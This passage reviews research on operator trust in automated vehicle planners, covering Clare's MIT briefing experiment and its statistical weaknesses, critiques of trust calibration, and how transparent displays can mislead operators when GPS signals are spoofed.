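Influencing trust before the mission starts would take less effort. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) tested this at MIT with 48 people, who each completed two 20-minute simulated missions. They supervised a team of uncrewed vehicles that searched an area, tracked targets and destroyed hostile ones. A computer planned the vehicles' work, but its plans were not the best possible, and operators could request new ones or add searches of their own. An operator who just accepted the computer's plans would have covered 56 per cent of the area. The average participant covered 63 per cent, so stepping in usually helped, although operators did worse than the computer's plans in 16 of the 96 missions.

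During training, one group read favourable comments by earlier users, another read unfavourable ones, and a third read none. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) quotes a comment of each kind. One user found the system "easy to use and intuitive to work with", and another "did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler".

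After training, people who had read favourable comments trusted the planner about 21 per cent more than those who had read unfavourable ones. The unfavourable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing. By the end of the experiment, the groups did not differ in trust or in the area they covered.

Clare did find a difference among the 18 participants who played computer games at least once a week. The five gamers who had read unfavourable comments covered about 10 per cent more area than the six who had read favourable ones. Those five also asked for new plans more often, spent less time studying each one and added more searches. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, concluded that gamers tend to trust automation too much and that a sceptical briefing can correct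 this.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference in area was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). A comparison of eight missions with eight others was significant (p = 0.046), but it treated missions by the same person as if different people had flown them, which makes a result look more certain than it is. Clare also compared the sceptical gamers with those who had read praise rather than with those who had read nothing, so the praise may have made one group worse instead of the criticism making the other better.

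The unfavourable comments may also have done harm. In 14 missions, operators destroyed a target they should have left alone. Operators who had read the unfavourable comments flew 11 of those missions, though they flew only about a third of all missions. These operators also took longer to answer two of the five messages and prompts that Clare used to measure spare attention. He thinks they were probably busier and missed or misunderstood an instruction about when to fire. The Psychologist reports the gamers' improvement but not these mistakes.

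A general warning lowers trust in everything the planner does, including what it does well. The unfavourable comments did not identify where the planner was weak. Operators briefed on a specific weakness, such as a tendency to leave the edges of the map unsearched, would know when to step in and when they didn't need to.

First experiences can act like a briefing. Hartzler's participants rejected more good suggestions during missions that had begun with three minutes of poor ones. A company that trains supervisors on a demonstration flight should therefore choose the flight carefully, because supervisors may come to trust the vehicle too much after a flawless flight or too little after a disastrous one.

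### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol think researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it doesn't suit. They give the example of a hiker at a fork in foggy mountains, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for her decision. She might have done better to turn back or wait for the fog to clear.

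They argue that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the machine and a fixed list of options. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions "small-world". In a "large-world" problem, people don't know all the possible outcomes or even all their options, and their goals may change as they think. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the theory of expected utility, considered it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large-world problems. The rule at the beginning of this section is a simple case of expected utility, so the objection applies to it too.

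Benk and Sokol also point out that trusting a machine is only one way to deal with uncertainty. A person can instead follow a fixed rule or proceed in small, reversible steps. They want AI tools to help people decide what they are trying to achieve and which method to use, as well as which option to pick. For example, a supervisor whose drone has planned a good route along a power line in rising wind may still need help deciding whether to fly at all that day.

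Benk and Sokol discuss a possible reply by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, who in 2024 used statistical decision theory to define good reliance. If researchers state the possible outcomes, how good or bad each one would be, and what each person could have known, they can calculate the best possible decision and measure how far people fall short of it. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

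People can often check whether a vehicle is working correctly. For example, they can check whether a drone is where the map shows it, or whether a car brakes for a stopped lorry. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration suits well-defined problems and note that the idea began with operators of industrial automation. Their criticism therefore doesn't apply to much of what a driver or drone supervisor does. It applies more to a remote agent who has to decide what 50 stranded robotaxis should do in a blacked-out city.

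The rule also requires less information than the critique implies. If a failure means a loss of 100,000 and a check means a loss of 5, the driver only has to judge whether the probability of failure is above 1 in 20,000, not know it exactly. If she isn't sure, she should keep watching. She can add options such as stopping or postponing the trip, each with its own loss.

Feng's paper doesn't address the critique, but it offers the most convincing reply. Feng keeps appropriate reliance as a goal but also wants researchers to measure separately whether the driver understands the situation and can take over in time. A driver may know exactly how good her car is and still be too sleepy to take over. This approach explains why operators need well-calibrated trust while recognizing that such trust doesn't guarantee a good decision.

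The critique is hardest to answer when someone is attacking the vehicle. An attacker can wait until the operator stops checking, so the probability of failure depends on the operator's own behavior. A record of 60,000 safe flights is little help in predicting what will happen during an attack.

### Clear displays of false data

A display can only show the information its software has, which limits how well transparency can help an operator notice when a vehicle is wrong. Suppose a counterfeit satellite signal slowly leads the power-line drone off its route. A transparent display might show strong reception from 12 satellites, a position error of less than two metres and a drone exactly on course. The error margin wouldn't warn the operator, because it covers ordinary reception errors but not a fake signal.

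These details can make the operator less likely to check. Suppose she puts the chance of spoofing at 1 per cent, losing the drone would cost 2,000, and comparing the camera with the map costs 5. The expected loss is 20, so she should compare them. Then she sees the strong reception. A good counterfeit would produce the same reading as a genuine signal, so her estimate should stay at 1 per cent. If she wrongly believes that such a reading is ten times as likely with a genuine signal, her estimate falls to about 0.1 per cent and the expected loss to 2. Checking now costs more than the loss she expects, so she decides not to check.

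This example is hypothetical, and experiments that feed false data to a transparent vehicle display are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from other uses of AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the kinds of display they liked and trusted least. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which plausible but incorrect explanations manipulated people's trust.

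Explanations can also help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*'s own question-answering experiment, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12 per cent. People in that task could check the evidence by reading the question, but the drone supervisor can't check a satellite signal by looking at a bar that shows its strength.

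A more useful display would therefore put the live camera picture beside a map of where the drone should be. Similarly, participants in Akash's experiment could compare the thermal images with the robot's conclusion.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also recommends making users answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they accept advice. This could prompt them to consider spoofing, which most pilots in the simulator studies failed to do by themselves. But the question takes time, and a supervisor with six drones might soon answer it without thinking. A designer could reserve it for regions where other aircraft report interference, and elsewhere add a short note to the position, such as "GPS only, not compared with camera". The note wouldn't detect an attack, but the supervisor could see from it that the reassuring figures all come from one source.
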